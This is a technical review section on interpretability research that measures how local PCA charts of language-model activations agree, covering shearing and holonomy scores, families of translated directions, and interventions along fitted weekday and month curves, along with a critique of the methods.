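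### Measuring disagreement in language models

Two preprints from March 2026 fit charts to language models and measure how well the charts agree. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) uses about 200,000 activations from layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on prose, web text and code. It groups them into 128 clusters and runs PCA with 32 axes in each. An activation is in the overlap between charts u and v if their centroids are the two nearest to it.

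He then compares two translations between the charts. One, Q, comes from the data: a linear regression predicts v's coordinates from u's on the overlap, and Q is the rotation or reflection closest to the fitted matrix. The other, P, comes from the axes alone, as the rotation or reflection closest to the matrix of their inner products. Their disagreement is the shearing score,

$$D_{\text{shear}} = \frac{\|Q-P\|_F}{2\sqrt{k}},$$

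where k is 32 and the double bars with F mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The matrix PᵀQ is the leftover disagreement on one overlap. Multiplying these matrices around a closed loop of charts gives h, and the holonomy score measures how far h is from doing nothing:

$$D_{\text{hol}} = \frac{\|h-I\|_F}{\sqrt{2k}}.$$

The average cosine between a direction and its translated version is 1 − 2D² for shearing and 1 − D² for holonomy, where D is the corresponding score. The angles in the table come from these formulas.

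| Charts | Median shearing | As an angle | Mean holonomy | As an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.21 | 24° | 0.55 | 46° |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.24 | 28° | 0.69 | 58° |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 | 20° | 0.55 | 45° |
| Llama, random axes | 0.64 | 80° | 1.00 | 90° |

The comparison with random axes shows that the local axes carry information about how neighbouring charts fit together. In Llama, both scores were highest at layer 4 and lowest at layer 12. With 64 or 256 clusters instead of 128, holonomy stayed between 0.54 and 0.58, and shearing fell somewhat as the charts got smaller.

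The remaining disagreement is harder to attribute to the model. On the eight-chart circle, the correct transition map has a constant shift of −0.69r, but the regression as Javidnia writes it has no constant term. Between two neighbouring charts, one coordinate is positive and the other negative throughout the overlap, so the regression gives a negative slope even though the two coordinates rise together. Q is then −1 and P is 1, so two perfectly compatible charts get the worst possible score. With 32 axes, a single reversed direction would give a shearing score of 0.18, close to the median for Llama. Small samples also inflate the score. On one overlap, it fell from 0.074 with 256 activations to 0.040 with 2,736.

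The loop scores add less information than they seem to. If the disagreements on different overlaps were unrelated, their average cosines would multiply, and about four overlaps at Llama's typical 24° would produce the loop average of 46°. Ordinary fitting errors that accumulate along a loop could also produce that average.

The formula for h has a deeper fault. PᵀQ takes u's coordinates to v's and back, so it acts inside chart u. Multiplying such matrices from different charts mixes coordinate systems that have no common axes. For example, if three charts have two axes each and every overlap has a leftover turn of 30° in the same direction, the loop total is 90°. Reversing one axis in one chart doesn't change its plane or its fit, but it changes that chart's turn to −30° and the total to 30°. The score therefore depends on arbitrary signs. According to the preprint's theorem it should not,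 but the theorem assumes matrices that lead from one chart to the next. Multiplying the translations Q around the loop, as in the Möbius test, would avoid the fault. The shearing score doesn't have it.

The experiments also don't show how much the partition depends on chance. Javidnia repeated the later steps with five random seeds and got nearly identical scores, with holonomy between 0.545 and 0.558, but he kept the clusters fixed. One could test the partition by rerunning the clustering and counting how often pairs of activations stay in the same cluster.

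*Semantic Sections* (Javidnia, 2026) uses the same charts to look for features whose direction differs from chart to chart. The procedure translates an axis from one chart to neighbouring charts, averages the versions that reach a chart by different routes, and drops charts where those versions disagree too much. The remaining directions form a family. Javidnia calls the family tree-local if its charts form no loop, globalizable if translating a direction around loops leaves it nearly unchanged, twisted if doing so turns it noticeably, and fragile if the family fails the thresholds.

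Starting from 512 axes per model and merging duplicates left Gemma with 14 globalizable families, 4 twisted, 8 tree-local and 40 fragile. Llama had 1 globalizable, 1 twisted, 2 tree-local and 32 fragile. Gemma's largest globalizable family covered 23 charts with nine independent loops. However, a threshold on a continuous quantity separates globalizable families from twisted ones. In Llama, going around the loop rotates the globalizable family by about 18° and the twisted family by about 22°.

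Javidnia points out that a tree-local family is weak evidence of anything, because without a loop no two routes between charts can give conflicting results. In Qwen, 192 of the 512 starts led to the same tree-local family of 15 charts.

In the main comparison, only 2.6% of 1,221 pairs of charts from the same globalizable family in Gemma had directions with a cosine above 0.5, while family membership identified every pair. That perfect score holds by construction, because a pair counts as correct if the method put both charts in one family. The low cosines would matter if they compared directions in the full activation space, but they mean little if they compare lists of 32 local coordinates. Two random lists of that length have an average absolute cosine of about 0.14, and the families in the examples average 0.12 to 0.35.

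Neither study shows that the translated directions respond to the same property of the text or have the same effect on the output. Their examples are only families of chart numbers. The results therefore show that neighbouring charts partly agree, but leave open whether a translated direction still represents the same feature.

### Moving along a curve

Interventions provide the missing kind of evidence for single curves. Wurgaft and colleagues, who found smooth changes along the weekday curve and jumps along straight lines, also measured how unnatural the outputs became. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each correct answer. They reduced these averages to 64 dimensions and drew a smooth curve through them. For each pair of answers, they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along the curve and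 along the straight line between them.

At every step they measured the distance between the output probabilities and a second curve, fitted to the unmodified model's probabilities. The first two numeric columns give the sum of these distances over the path. The last two show how well distances between activations, measured along the curve or in a straight line, correlate with distances between the corresponding outputs.

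| Feature | Off-course distance, curve | Off-course distance, straight | Correlation, curve | Correlation, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words became more likely than any single day or month. The group also ran the experiment in reverse by choosing a natural sequence of outputs, searching for activations that produce it, and comparing the resulting path with the curve. For weekdays, the curve matched the path with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the R² was only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line. The method also extended to surfaces. When a prompt arranged arbitrary words in a five-by-five grid, moving along one coordinate of the fitted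 surface changed the row but not the column.

The comparison favours the curve in one respect. A path along the curve from Tuesday to Friday passes through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, where the model's answer is bound to look natural, and the straight line misses them. A fairer comparison would use straight segments from each day to the next, which is close to what a set of charts provides.

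On the eight-chart circle, such a path is easy to describe. To go from Monday to Thursday, we raise the coordinate in the first chart to 0.40r, where its line meets the next one, switch to the next chart at −0.40r, and continue through the third to the fourth. This path stays within 0.055r of the circle. The straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.78r away from it in the middle, and steering directly towards a distant chart's centroid cuts the same corner. To leave the rest of the activation alone, each step changes only the part that the charts describe:

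$$x' = x + (c_b + A_b t_b) - (c_a + A_a t_a).$$

If the second chart's axis is reversed and the transition map omits the sign change, the path enters the chart at the wrong end and jumps 0.8r, almost the distance from one day to the next.

Wurgaft and colleagues knew the order of the days before they drew the curve, which they list as a limitation. A mixture trained on general text has to recover the order, and distances between centroids are not always a reliable guide to it. In a small video model of a car in a valley, the curve of positions folds back on itself, so distant positions have nearby activations. Straight-line distances between activations had a correlation of only 0.06 with distances in the model's output. Shared responsibility and the routing frequencies of an atlas autoencoder could also make distant parts of the curve look like neighbours if two stretches came close enough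 to touch. When weekdays and months add together in one activation, a path through the weekdays also has to connect neighbours that differ in day but not in month.
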